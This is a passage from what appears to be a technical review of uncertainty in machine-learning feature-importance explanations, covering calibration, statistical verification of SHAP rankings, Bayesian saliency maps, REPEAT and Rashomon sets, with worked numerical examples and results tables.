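GPEC's uncertainty fell the most on the tabular datasets, but on the two image datasets the uncertainty from BayesSHAP and BayesLIME fell by about as much. Their fall makes sense if a more regular network is closer to linear around each input, because *s*² then shrinks and the intervals narrow. CXPlain's uncertainty did not fall consistently.

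GPEC was also much faster once trained. It took 0.11 seconds to estimate uncertainty for 100 census records, compared with 91 seconds for BayesLIME and 140 seconds for BayesSHAP. For 100 MNIST images, it took 13 seconds, while the other two each took more than 11 hours. These times exclude GPEC's training, which includes the slow step of finding the boundary.

The comparison favours methods that respond to the boundary, as Hill and colleagues designed GPEC to do, but it doesn't test whether the uncertainty predicts errors in the scores. GPEC's variance depends on the inputs, the boundary and the explainer's reported noise, but not on the explanations themselves, so it is the same whether neighbouring explanations agree or conflict. The boundary part of the variance is also identical for every feature, so it can indicate that the whole explanation may not carry over to similar inputs, but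 it can't help users decide whether income outranks debts.

### What the model does with altered inputs

LIME, KernelSHAP and their Bayesian versions all take the model's outputs on perturbations at face value. But a photograph with half its patches blacked out looks nothing like the training data, and the model's stated probabilities may be unreliable there. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured this as calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy. (This concerns predictions, whereas the coverage table concerns intervals for scores.)

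Temperature scaling, a common fix for poor calibration, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Fitting that constant on ordinary images can worsen calibration on altered ones. For one image classifier, a vision transformer, it raised the largest calibration error under blacked-out patches from 0.26 to 0.31. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, reduced that error to 0.008 by fitting a separate constant for each level of alteration, such as 40–50% of features replaced.

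For example, suppose a two-class model's raw output is 4 on the full input and 1 without income. The probabilities are 0.98 and 0.73, so income's importance score is 0.25. If calibration shows that raw outputs on altered inputs should be divided by 2, the second probability becomes 0.62 and the score rises to 0.36. More perturbations would not reveal this difference, and a narrow interval around 0.25 would exclude the recalibrated score.

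Recalibration made explanations less sensitive to small input changes for every image classifier and explainer that Decker and colleagues tested. It also improved rankings of features across whole datasets. When they removed the three top-ranked features from an electricity-price dataset and retrained the model, its loss rose by 33% with the recalibrated ranking and by 24% with the original. In an earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), recalibrated explanations of photographs also better matched the regions people consider important.

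Their theory offers less support for individual explanations. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the original scores and the perfectly calibrated ones is at most twice the largest calibration error plus √(8 log(1/δ)). At 95% confidence, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference can never exceed 4, and the bound gives no information at that confidence level.

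One argument against recalibrating is that a model's overconfident outputs are part of what it computes, so they matter if the purpose is to explain that computation. ReCalX never changes which class the model ranks first, but it changes the probabilities the explainer uses to compute its scores. A bank checking whether its model treats applicants consistently may want the original scores, while a scientist using a model to learn which measurements carry information about a disease has more reason to recalibrate.

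How a feature is represented in the data can change its score more than sampling noise does. Patel kept the random forest fixed but replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of one of three equal-width bins. The typical KernelSHAP score for age changed 59 times as much as it did between repeated runs. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people, and the overall ranking of features stayed almost the same. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, rounding the ages is equivalent to explaining the same model for a person of the rounded age, compared with other people whose ages are also rounded. Both scores can therefore be correct for their own inputs, but an interval that reflects only variation between runs would be far too narrow to contain both.

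## Testing whether a ranking of features is real

BayesLIME puts an interval around each score, but many users of importance scores care mainly about the order. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, give the example of genetic studies that identify hundreds of variants linked to a disease, when a laboratory can afford to test a few dozen at most. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, keep the point scores and add an error guarantee for their order. Their method works for LIME and for SHAP scores, which estimate Shapley values.

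### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the order

Two features' scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, as Nicholls (2016) explains in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*. If two scores have independent errors and 95% intervals of ±3 and ±4, the 95% interval for their difference is ±5, the square root of 3² + 4², not ±7. Scores of 20 and 14 would then have overlapping intervals, 17 to 23 and 10 to 18, but their difference of 6 is statistically significant because it exceeds 5.

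Correlation changes the calculation, as it did for Ana's and Ben's edges. If the errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation *r*, the variance of the difference is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂.

With *r* = 0.5, the interval of ±5 shrinks to ±3.6, which the two separate intervals don't show.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, found a similar problem with worst-case intervals. They measured how far SHAP scores could move if a few extra patients of unknown diagnosis joined a decision tree's training data. For one patient whom the tree classed as non-diabetic, adding two patients gave scores ranging in size from 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose, 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index, and 0.053 to 0.073 for age. Glucose and body mass index are the top two, but their intervals overlap. The lowest glucose score and the highest body mass index score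 may come from different assumptions about the extra patients, so glucose might still rank first under every assumption. Zhu and colleagues recommend computing the range of the difference between two scores directly, but leave this for future work.

A second difficulty is the number of comparisons. Twenty features form 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally important and we tested each pair at the 5% level, we would expect nine or ten false orderings.

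Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, correct for this. They test every pair in both directions and apply Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest of *m* p-values with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails. Each feature then gets an interval of possible ranks, and the probability that all the intervals are correct is at least 1 − α. The threshold is strict. With 20 features there are 380 one-sided tests, so at the 5% level the gap with the smallest p-value must be at least about 3.65 standard errors to pass. In simulations with a 90% coverage target, the rank intervals were all correct almost 100% of the time.

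### Verifying ranks from the top down

Goldwasser and Hooker avoid most of this penalty by testing only whether the highest ranks are right, starting with the first.

Let *x*₁ be the largest estimated score, *x*ⱼ that of another feature, and φ₁ and φⱼ the scores the explainer would reach with unlimited samples. The null hypothesis is that at least one other feature has φⱼ ≥ φ₁, given that feature 1 came out on top. For each rival, the test uses the gap in standard errors:

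*z*₁ⱼ = (*x*₁ − *x*ⱼ)/√(σ₁² + σⱼ²).

The p-value is the chance of a lead at least this large if the two features were truly tied, divided by the chance that feature 1 would rank first. When feature 1 is compared with the runner-up, the divisor is one half, which doubles the one-sided p-value. This doubling corrects for choosing the winner after looking at the scores.

Feature 1 is verified only if the test rejects a tie with every rival. No further correction is necessary, because if feature 1 is not really the best, some rival truly equals or beats it, and a false verification would require rejecting a tie with that rival too, which happens with probability at most α. Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, proved that for independent scores the procedure reduces to checking that the smallest *z*₁ⱼ reaches the usual two-sided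 threshold, which is 1.96 at the 5% level.

The smallest *z* may belong to a feature other than the runner-up. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example with four precise scores and one very noisy score that has the highest true mean. Testing the winner against only the runner-up at the 5% level falsely verified the winner at least 34.4% of the time. In one possible draw, that test gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, while the full test gave 0.42.

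If the first rank passes, the procedure tests the second feature against everything below it, and continues until a test fails. It returns the number of verified ranks, which can be zero. The probability that a run reports any wrong rank is at most α.

A separate test checks the top-*K* set and ignores the order within it. The user fixes *K* in advance, and every feature inside the set must beat every feature outside it. For the top five of 20 features, that requires 75 comparisons.

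The guarantee assumes that the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. Averages over many random samples are roughly normal, and their variances are easy to estimate. Shapley Sampling scores are independent because the method draws separate feature subsets for each one, but KernelSHAP scores are not, because they all use the same perturbations. Chen and colleagues object that real scores rarely meet the normality and independence assumptions. Sood's general test doesn't require independence, but users have to estimate the correlations between scores.

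### Income, debts and savings

Suppose an explainer gives a loan applicant's income a score of 0.30, her debts 0.21 and her savings 0.17, with independent standard errors of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04. The 95% intervals for income (0.24 to 0.36) and debts (0.15 to 0.27) overlap.

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error of the gap | *z* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debts | 0.09 | 0.042 | 2.12 | 0.034 |
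| Income and savings | 0.13 | 0.050 | 2.60 | 0.009 |
| Debts and savings | 0.04 | 0.050 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The larger p-value for income is 0.034, so its first place is verified at the 5% level despite the overlap. The procedure then tests debts against savings only. The p-value is 0.42, well above 0.05, so the procedure stops with one verified rank. The top-two set is not verified either, because debts might not belong in it.

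Holm's procedure is stricter here. The smallest p-value from the six one-sided tests, 0.0047 for income over savings, is below 0.05/6. The next smallest, 0.017 for income over debts, is above 0.05/5. Income could therefore rank first or second.

### Sampling until the top ranks are stable

When a test fails to confirm a rank, we can draw more samples and test again. But stopping at the first success raises the error rate, because each new test is another chance to mistake random noise for a real gap. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two algorithms to deal with this.

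SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples and applies a stricter test, adapted from Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. It divides the likelihood of the data under the observed gap by the likelihood of the same data under a tie. It verifies the order when this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where β is the accepted rate of missed differences. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the ratio must reach 8. For the top two features, this requires a gap of about 2.35 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a single test.

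StableSHAP discards the samples for the two features that it couldn't separate and draws new ones. It estimates how many each feature needs from

*n* = (*q*/gap)² × (*v*₁ + *v*₂),

where *q* is the normal threshold and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of single samples. If the scores for debts and savings came from 100 samples each, the variances are 0.09 and 0.16, and *n* = (1.96/0.04)² × 0.25, or about 600 samples per feature. Income keeps its original 100. If the true gap were only 0.02, the number would rise to about 2,400.

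Even if the true gap is 0.04, the test on 600 new samples will succeed only about half the time, because the expected *z* is exactly 1.96. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a buffer of around 10% to the sample size, which raises the success rate to only 54%. Repeated attempts are therefore likely, and they weaken the guarantee. New samples make each test independent of the last, but the chance of a false ordering still grows with each attempt. For two tied features, three tests at the 10% level produce at least one false ordering 27% of the time.

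SPRT-SHAP has a related weakness. It estimates the gap from the same data it tests, but Wald's guarantee applies only to hypotheses fixed in advance. With unlimited sampling, the estimates for two tied features would eventually differ by more than 2.35 standard errors by chance. Limiting the number of samples reduces both problems but does not remove them.

One way to handle near-ties is to tolerate small mistakes. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes an earlier algorithm, SHAP@K, which guarantees with high probability that no feature is on the wrong side of the cutoff by more than a chosen amount. Goldwasser and Hooker criticise this guarantee because it allows wrong features into the top-k set. But for many users, confusing scores of 0.170 and 0.171 would do no harm, and avoiding the mistake could take a huge number of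 samples.

Kolpaczki and colleagues also point out that sharing samples between features can help identify the top ones. If two scores each have a standard error of 0.03, the standard error of their difference is 0.042 when they are independent but 0.019 when their correlation is 0.8. StableSHAP does not have this advantage because it samples each feature separately.

### Error rates and sampling costs

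Goldwasser and Hooker tested their methods on small neural networks trained on five tabular datasets: Adult, Portuguese Bank, German Credit, and two on breast cancer, BRCA and WBC. They explained 30 inputs from each dataset and repeated every explanation 50 times. They counted a run as an error if it verified a result that differed from the most common one across the 50 runs. A run that verified nothing counted as correct.

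The table shows the highest error rate among the 30 inputs, with α set to 10%. The first results column is for the test of existing Shapley Sampling scores. A dash means the algorithm too rarely verified the ranks within its sample limit.

| Dataset | Features | Existing scores | StableSHAP, top 2 in order | StableSHAP, top 5 in order | SPRT-SHAP, top 2 in order | SPRT-SHAP, top 5 in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
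| Adult | 12 | 6% | 8% | 6% | 0% | – |
| Bank | 16 | 4% | 6% | 10% | 0% | – |
| BRCA | 20 | 8% | 6% | 10% | – | – |
| German Credit | 20 | 8% | 4% | 4% | 0% | – |
| WBC | 30 | 8% | 0% | 6% | 0% | – |

No error rate exceeded α, here or at the other levels tested. For existing scores, the highest rate was 4% at the 5% level and 12% at the 20% level. KernelSHAP's error rates also stayed within α, so the correlation among its scores did not appear to push them above it.

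The results for the two sampling algorithms are less reassuring about near-ties. They include only inputs on which the algorithm verified the top ranks in at least 90% of runs, which probably excludes many of the inputs where repeated testing would cause the most errors. The most common result could also be wrong when two features are almost tied. Goldwasser and Hooker argue that computing exact Shapley values takes too much computation with many features, but an exact check was feasible for Adult, which has only 4,096 feature subsets.

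The German Credit results show that little of a typical ranking may be reliable. On more than 25% of inputs, the test could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level. The median number of verified ranks was one at that level and two at the 20% level, and the maximum was six. These scores came from about 2,000 samples, the default in the standard SHAP software.

Neuhof and Benjamini's method with Holm's correction generally verified fewer ranks on the same dataset, partly because its guarantee applies to the intervals for every feature's rank, including those at the bottom. This broader guarantee doesn't help a user who needs only the top few features.

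StableSHAP began with 100 samples per feature and could draw up to 10,000. Each sample compares two feature subsets, with ten model runs for each, so the initial round on Adult takes 24,000 runs. On one Adult input, marital status led by so much that it needed only its first 100 samples. Most of the extra samples went to features near the cutoff or with noisy scores. With the same total number of samples, ordinary Shapley Sampling made more ranking errors in every setting. SPRT-SHAP checked its results every 1,000 samples, up to 50,000, and often needed more samples than StableSHAP.

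For LIME, Goldwasser and Hooker adapted S-LIME, an existing method that adds features to the explanation one at a time and generates new data at each step. They divided α by the number of features to be ranked, so a top-five list at the 10% level allows each step a 2% error rate. The highest error rate was 8%, at the 20% level. On Adult and BRCA, the method failed to verify the top five within 100,000 samples.

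### When an order is enough

A verified order is most useful when the decision depends only on which features come first and a wrong choice has serious consequences. This can be true for a laboratory choosing genes to test, although the number of genes can make verification impractical. Chen and colleagues left Goldwasser and Hooker's method out of their simulations with 500 features because repeated sampling would have taken too much computation. Their own method, RAMPART, repeatedly discards the lower-ranked half of the features and uses its remaining computation on the rest. They prove that RAMPART gives the right order with enough sampling, but they don't provide a test of whether a particular list is right.

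A distribution is more useful than the test when the user has to act on an uncertain order. The test can't verify that debts ranks above savings. But if we treat the errors as normal and have no prior preference, the same numbers imply a 79% probability that debts matters more, so someone who can investigate only one of the two should choose debts.

A ranking also doesn't show the size of the gap between features, which can matter more than their order. Nicholls warns that with enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, even one between 20.00 and 20.01. If a test verifies that income ranks first, income could therefore matter three times as much as debts or only 1% more. Sood's method can give a lower bound on the gap between the top features and the rest.

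The 5% error rate applies to each explanation separately. If a bank verified rankings for 1,000 applicants, up to 50 of those rankings could contain a mistake, on average, even if every assumption held.

The guarantee also covers only sampling error, for one fixed model and one definition of importance. Retraining the model or using a different rule for removing features could change a verified order. For example, if one feature is an exact copy of another, enough samples would verify an order under the rule that gives one of them all the credit. Under the rule that splits the credit equally, the two features are tied, so any verified order would be false.

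## Image and signal maps with uncertainty at each point: Bayesian networks and REPEAT

Bayesian neural networks can include the model uncertainty that a verified ranking leaves out. An ordinary network has a single value for each weight, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas a Bayesian one has a probability distribution over the weights. We can draw many networks from this distribution, explain each one's output for the same input, and see how much the explanations differ. For an image or an electrical signal, the result is a saliency map with a spread of importance scores at every pixel or moment.

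### From uncertain weights to uncertain maps

Let θ be the network's weights and *D* the training data. The distribution over weights is the posterior

*p*(θ | *D*) ∝ *p*(*D* | θ) *p*(θ),

which favours weights that fit the data and have a high prior probability *p*(θ). For an input *x*, an explainer turns each set of weights into a map *R*(*x*, θ) with one relevance score per pixel. The explanation distribution gives any set *A* of maps the probability of drawing weights whose map is in *A*:

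*Q*(*A*) = Pr(*R*(*x*, θ) ∈ *A*).

In practice, we draw a set of weights, compute the map, and repeat, often 100 times.

The exact posterior of a large network is too hard to compute, so researchers draw from an approximation. The usual ones are:

- **Monte Carlo dropout** switches off a different random set of units for each draw.
- **The Laplace approximation** places a normal distribution around the trained weights. It is narrow in directions where a small change would raise the loss sharply, and wide where a change would hardly matter.
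- **A deep ensemble** trains several networks from different random starts and treats each as one draw.

Chen, Yu and their co-authors separate the error due to this approximation from the error due to a limited number of draws in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a pixel's relevance lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in its average over *N* draws is at most

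*d*(*P*, *Q*) + √(log(2/δ)/(2*N*)).

Here *P* is the explanation distribution under the exact posterior, *Q* is the approximate one, and *d* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn *P* into *Q*. At 95% confidence, the second term is 0.14 for 100 draws and 0.014 for 10,000. The first term doesn't depend on *N*, so more draws can't reduce it. Estimating it requires a reference distribution that is seldom available.

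### Bayesian layer-wise relevance propagation

*How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the network's score for a class and passes it back through the layers. In the basic version, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. Every pixel ends up with a positive or negative score. Bayesian LRP computes a map of these scores for each sampled network, then takes percentiles at each pixel.

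In one example, a network classified a photograph as a castle, and standard LRP gave positive relevance to both the castle and a gas lamppost. At the 5th percentile, the castle's relevance stayed positive but the lamppost's turned negative, so the sign of the lamppost's relevance varied among the sampled networks. In another example, a network had learned to recognise horses partly from an unrelated watermark that appeared on many horse photographs. The watermark's relevance was positive even at the 5th percentile, so the sampled networks relied on it consistently.

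In a later paper, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Bykov, Höhne and colleagues named three summaries. The Average is the mean map, the Intersection is the 5th percentile, and the Union is the 95th.

Suppose pixel A has positive relevance in 60 of 100 draws. The table compares it with two other pixels.

| Pixel | Relevance in 100 draws | Average | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
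| A | 0.5 in 60 draws, −0.3 in 40 | 0.18 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.18 in all draws | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.5 in 60 draws, −1 in 40 | −0.10 | −1 | 0.5 |

The Average map can't distinguish A from B, although every sampled network agrees about B. For A, the Intersection map shows evidence against the class and the Union map shows strong evidence for it. C is also positive in 60% of draws, but its mean is negative because its negative scores are larger. None of the three maps shows the 60%, so Bykov and colleagues add a fourth summary, based on how often a pixel's relevance exceeds a small threshold.

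The 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 independent draws, but it would have one of 22 points with an ensemble of five networks, where 60% means three networks. With only five scores, the 5th and 95th percentiles would be the lowest and highest scores.

Taking percentiles pixel by pixel also hides how pixels vary together. Suppose half the networks recognise a cat by its left ear and half by its right. The Intersection map shows neither ear, and the Union map shows both, although no sampled network uses both. To recover such alternatives, Bykov and colleagues cluster whole maps by similarity. For one image of trousers, maps from a dropout network formed seven clusters.

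### Finding the object

Bykov and colleagues first tested the percentile maps by replacing pixels with random values in order of relevance and tracking how fast the true class's score fell. On 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 photographs, the 5th-percentile map identified the most relevant pixels better than standard LRP. On the digits, the advantage held for about the first 12% of pixels. The conservative maps were worse at finding moderately relevant pixels.

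The later paper used 10,000 images of handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so the digit is the only useful part of each image. In the table, AUC is the probability that a pixel on the digit scores higher than one outside it, and mass is the share of positive relevance that falls on the digit. Both are percentages.

| Map | Ensemble AUC | Ensemble mass | Laplace AUC | Laplace mass | Dropout AUC | Dropout mass |
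|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | – | 53.5 | 84.6 | 53.5 | 91.8 |
| Average | 49.7 | 93.6 | 50.3 | 85.1 | 51.2 | 91.4 |
| Intersection | 15.6 | 100.0 | 14.9 | 78.3 | 17.0 | 98.8 |
| Union | 87.7 | 77.4 | 86.3 | 70.0 | 85.8 | 87.0 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the Union map covers more of the object, while positive pixels in the Intersection map are very likely to lie on the object. The second conclusion doesn't hold as well for the Laplace approximation, where the Intersection map had a lower mass score than a single network. That score's standard deviation across images was 41 points, about what it would be if a fifth of the images scored 0 and the rest scored nearly 100. This could happen if some Intersection maps had no positive pixels.

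The AUC results suggest that the digit's pixels differ from the background more in their spread than in their average. The Average map does no better than chance. A pixel with a mean of zero and a wide spread has a high 95th percentile and a low 5th percentile, so it ranks above a stable background pixel in the Union map and below it in the Intersection map. A pixel may therefore score high in the Union map only because the networks disagree strongly about it.

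On microscope images of lung tissue, AUC for locating cancer cells rose from 60% at the 1st percentile to 72% at the 99th, compared with 65% for a single network. Bykov and colleagues suggest high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is the main concern. They measured AUC only on images that contained cancer, so the result doesn't show how much healthy tissue the Union map would flag.

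Outside image recognition, Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2022) explained a network that predicts ocean circulation regimes from eight features. They computed LRP maps and exact Shapley values for sampled networks, and had more confidence in a relevance score when its sign was the same in every sample. They also compared the explanations with physical theory, which can expose a spurious correlation even when every sampled network has learned it and the scores vary little across samples.

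### Voltage signals

Disturbances in an electricity grid include sags (drops in voltage), swells (rises) and flicker (repeated fluctuations). Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, explained a network that recognises 15 types of disturbance from ten cycles of voltage. They used occlusion, which slides a one-cycle window along the signal, sets the signal inside it to zero, and records how much the probability of the class falls at each position. They computed a map of these drops for each of 100 networks drawn from a Laplace approximation.

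In one example, three sampled networks correctly classified a signal as a combination of flicker and sag, with about equal certainty. Their maps differed on whether the classification relied on the flicker, the sag or both, so an engineer with a single map would see only one of these explanations.

The improvement in locating disturbances was small on average. The next table compares the map from the original network with the 5th-percentile map on 3,000 artificial signals. Mass is again the share of relevance inside the disturbance. Overlap is the Jaccard index between the disturbance and an equal number of top-ranked points.

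| Disturbance | Mass, original | Mass, 5th percentile | Overlap, original | Overlap, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 types | 0.641 | 0.656 | 0.677 | 0.643 |
| Swell | 0.437 | 0.627 | 0.748 | 0.603 |
| Oscillatory transient | 0.617 | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.606 |
| Sag | 0.363 | 0.323 | 0.299 | 0.276 |
| Interruption | 0.125 | 0.078 | 0.152 | 0.117 |

The 5th-percentile map put slightly more relevance inside the disturbance overall but covered less of it, and both changes were statistically significant. Eight of the 15 disturbance types last for nearly the whole recording, so almost any map scores close to 1 on them, which shrinks the average difference between maps.

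The 5th-percentile map also explained the original network slightly less faithfully. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi removed parts of 150 signals in order of relevance, and the network's confidence fell more slowly when the parts were ranked by the 5th-percentile map than by the network's ordinary occlusion map. An engineer auditing the deployed network may therefore prefer the ordinary map.

The intervals were very wide. On clean signals, the 5th and 95th percentiles were on average 0.83 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this width may come from rescaling each sampled map to run from 0 to 1 before taking percentiles, which makes a network that barely responds to occlusion look as sensitive as one that responds strongly.

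In the companion study, *A Unified Framework*, Chen, Yu and their co-authors compared approximations on a smaller network. On the seven types of disturbance that don't fill the recording, overlap was 0.257 for a single network and 0.299 for the average map of a five-network ensemble. The average maps from Laplace and dropout were no better than the single network, at 0.257 and 0.252. The ensemble did worse than the single network on interruptions and oscillatory transients, and a smaller share of its relevance fell inside the disturbance (0.147, compared with 0.173 for the single network).

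### How the choice of posterior sets the spread

A Laplace approximation needs a setting for how tightly the prior holds the weights near their trained values. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi compared two rules for choosing it. One balances accurate predictions on validation data against high uncertainty on random noise, and the other maximises an estimate of how probable the training data are under the model.

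The version of the approximation that varied only the network's last layer had an accuracy of 99.33% under both rules. But the sampled networks' disagreement about the predicted class, measured by mutual information, was 0.25 under the first rule and 1.15 under the second. The disagreement was 0.004 for a five-network ensemble. We therefore can't use accuracy to determine which amount of disagreement is right.

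The companion study needed a much larger adjustment. Its Laplace approximation initially made the weights vary far too much, so Chen, Yu and their co-authors multiplied the estimated curvature of the loss by 17.5 billion to make the sampled networks' confidence match validation results. This is a reasonable way to correct predictions, but it doesn't show that the explanations vary by the right amount.

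*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) proposes that a network's explanations should become more uncertain when we destroy what it has learned, either by randomising its weights layer by layer or by training it on shuffled labels. On a dataset of California house prices, only ensembles passed this test consistently. With Flipout, which fits a normal distribution to the weights, randomising more layers made the explanations *less* uncertain.

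They also report that dropout passed a test on small photographs. That test was weaker because it measured how similar the spread maps were before and after randomisation. Similarity can fall whether the spread grows or shrinks, and with one explainer the maps became almost blank.

The coverage test in *A Unified Framework* is limited to checking whether intervals built from some draws contain new draws from the same approximation. For a five-network ensemble, the range of four networks' scores should contain the fifth's score 60% of the time, because the fifth is equally likely to have any of the five ranks and falls outside only if it is highest or lowest. The measured rate was 60.1%. Intervals from dropout also matched their expected rates, while those from Laplace fell short by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points.

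These rates would look just as good if the approximate posterior were ten times too narrow, because the new draws would be too narrow as well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't compare the intervals with the true posterior.

### REPEAT: is the pixel above the threshold?

*REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2025) keeps the network fixed and varies the explainer, so it measures explainer uncertainty and needs no distribution over weights. It explains a representation, the list of numbers a network computes from an image before any classification.

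REPEAT builds on an earlier method, RELAX, which multiplies the image by many random masks and measures how similar each masked image's representation is to the original's. A pixel's importance is the average similarity, weighted by each mask's value at that pixel. RELAX also reports the variance of these similarities. Like the spread of an effect across prompts, this variance wouldn't shrink with more masks.

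The supplement to *REPEAT* points out that the variance of a pixel's score doesn't show whether the pixel is certainly important. Suppose we call a pixel important if its score is above 2. Scores of 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2 are both well above 2, so we can be sure both pixels are important, although the second score is much less precise.

REPEAT runs RELAX ten times with new masks. In each run, it counts a pixel as important if its score is at least the average for the image. The pixel's importance is then a Bernoulli variable, equal to 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and its uncertainty is the variance, *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is the fraction of runs in which the pixel counts as important, six runs out of ten give *p* = 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.24, while ten out of ten give an uncertainty of zero. As with edge masks, the variance adds nothing for a reader who already has *p*. But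 *p* is informative here, because a value near one half shows that the runs disagree.

REPEAT's actual formula also multiplies each 1 by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in that run, so that it can rank the important pixels. A pixel that all ten runs mark as important, but with half the highest score, therefore gets *p* = 0.5 and the largest possible uncertainty, even though the runs agree. This matters little when scores are close together, as in one RELAX example where they range from about 0.79 to 0.81. It could matter more with KernelSHAP, which Wickstrøm and colleagues also tried as the base method.

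### Unusual inputs as a test of uncertainty

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested whether uncertainty is higher on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike the network's training data. They combined the pixel uncertainties into one number per image and used it to separate satellite images from ordinary photographs in the PASCAL VOC and COCO datasets. The networks were ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT). For explainers with no uncertainty estimate of their own, they measured the spread over ten copies of each image with random parts removed. The table shows AUC in percent, where 100 means that every satellite image had higher uncertainty than every photograph.

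| Method | VOC, ResNet50 | VOC, ViT | COCO, ResNet50 | COCO, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 79.7 | 0.2 | 96.9 | 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 78.2 | 0.1 | 82.3 | 0.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 99.8 | 0.2 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| RELAX | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| REPEAT | 100.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 93.9 |

REPEAT did best in every column. RELAX's AUC of 0 means it also separated the two groups perfectly, but with lower uncertainty on the satellite images. Satellite images differ from photographs in texture and detail as well as in familiarity, so a statistic that responds to texture could separate them in either direction.

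Wickstrøm and colleagues also used REPEAT to detect poisoned data, meaning images that an attacker has altered to corrupt training. They describe the results as encouraging and found that uncertainty was essential for good performance. In a sanity check, they compared uncertainty maps from trained networks with those from networks with random weights. REPEAT was the only method whose maps were more focused for the trained networks.

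Explanation uncertainty was a much poorer detector in the voltage study. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi tried to distinguish real signals (104 windows cut from 26 recordings) from the artificial test signals. The entropy of the original network's prediction, which requires no explanation, had an AUC of 99%. The average width of the explanation intervals had an AUC of 54% when they varied the whole network with Laplace, and 73% with an ensemble. For signals at 52 Hz instead of the usual 50, the whole-network Laplace intervals had an AUC of only 34%, so they tended to be narrower on these unfamiliar signals.

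Flagging unusual inputs is useful because it can warn a user to distrust both the prediction and its explanation. But success at this task is weak evidence that the uncertainty at any single pixel is right. Randomly rearranging the uncertainties among the pixels of each image would make the uncertainty map meaningless without changing the image's total uncertainty or the AUC. As in the tests of BetaExplainer, the AUC also doesn't measure whether the intervals have the right width.

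Poor detection also doesn't prove that the intervals are bad, because all plausible networks might rely on the same part of an unfamiliar signal. A narrow interval would then be correct.

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi point out that a real coverage test needs reference explanations of the same quantity, on the same scale, so knowing where a disturbance occurred isn't enough. For a small network, one could approximate the exact posterior with a very long Markov chain simulation, compute a map for each draw, and compare the resulting intervals with those from the Laplace approximation, dropout or an ensemble.

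REPEAT would be easier to check because its network is fixed. One could run RELAX with enough masks that the scores stop changing, then check whether about 80% of the pixels that passed the threshold in eight of ten shorter runs also pass it in this longer one.

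## Importance across many equally good models

A Bayesian neural network describes uncertainty over networks of a single design, but models with quite different structures often fit the same data about as well and can rely on different features. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest possible loss. *VAR* (2025), summarizing earlier theory, explains that these sets can be large because a finite dataset can't separate all the good models, and that noisy data tend to enlarge them.

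The choice of model can change a feature ranking substantially. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. τ was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a bank dataset, where the best tree's ranking agreed with the larger set's slightly less than a random ranking would on average. Using the best 100 trees instead of the single best raised τ to 0.89 on the diabetes dataset and 0.64 on the bank dataset.

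### What the model uses and what matters in the data

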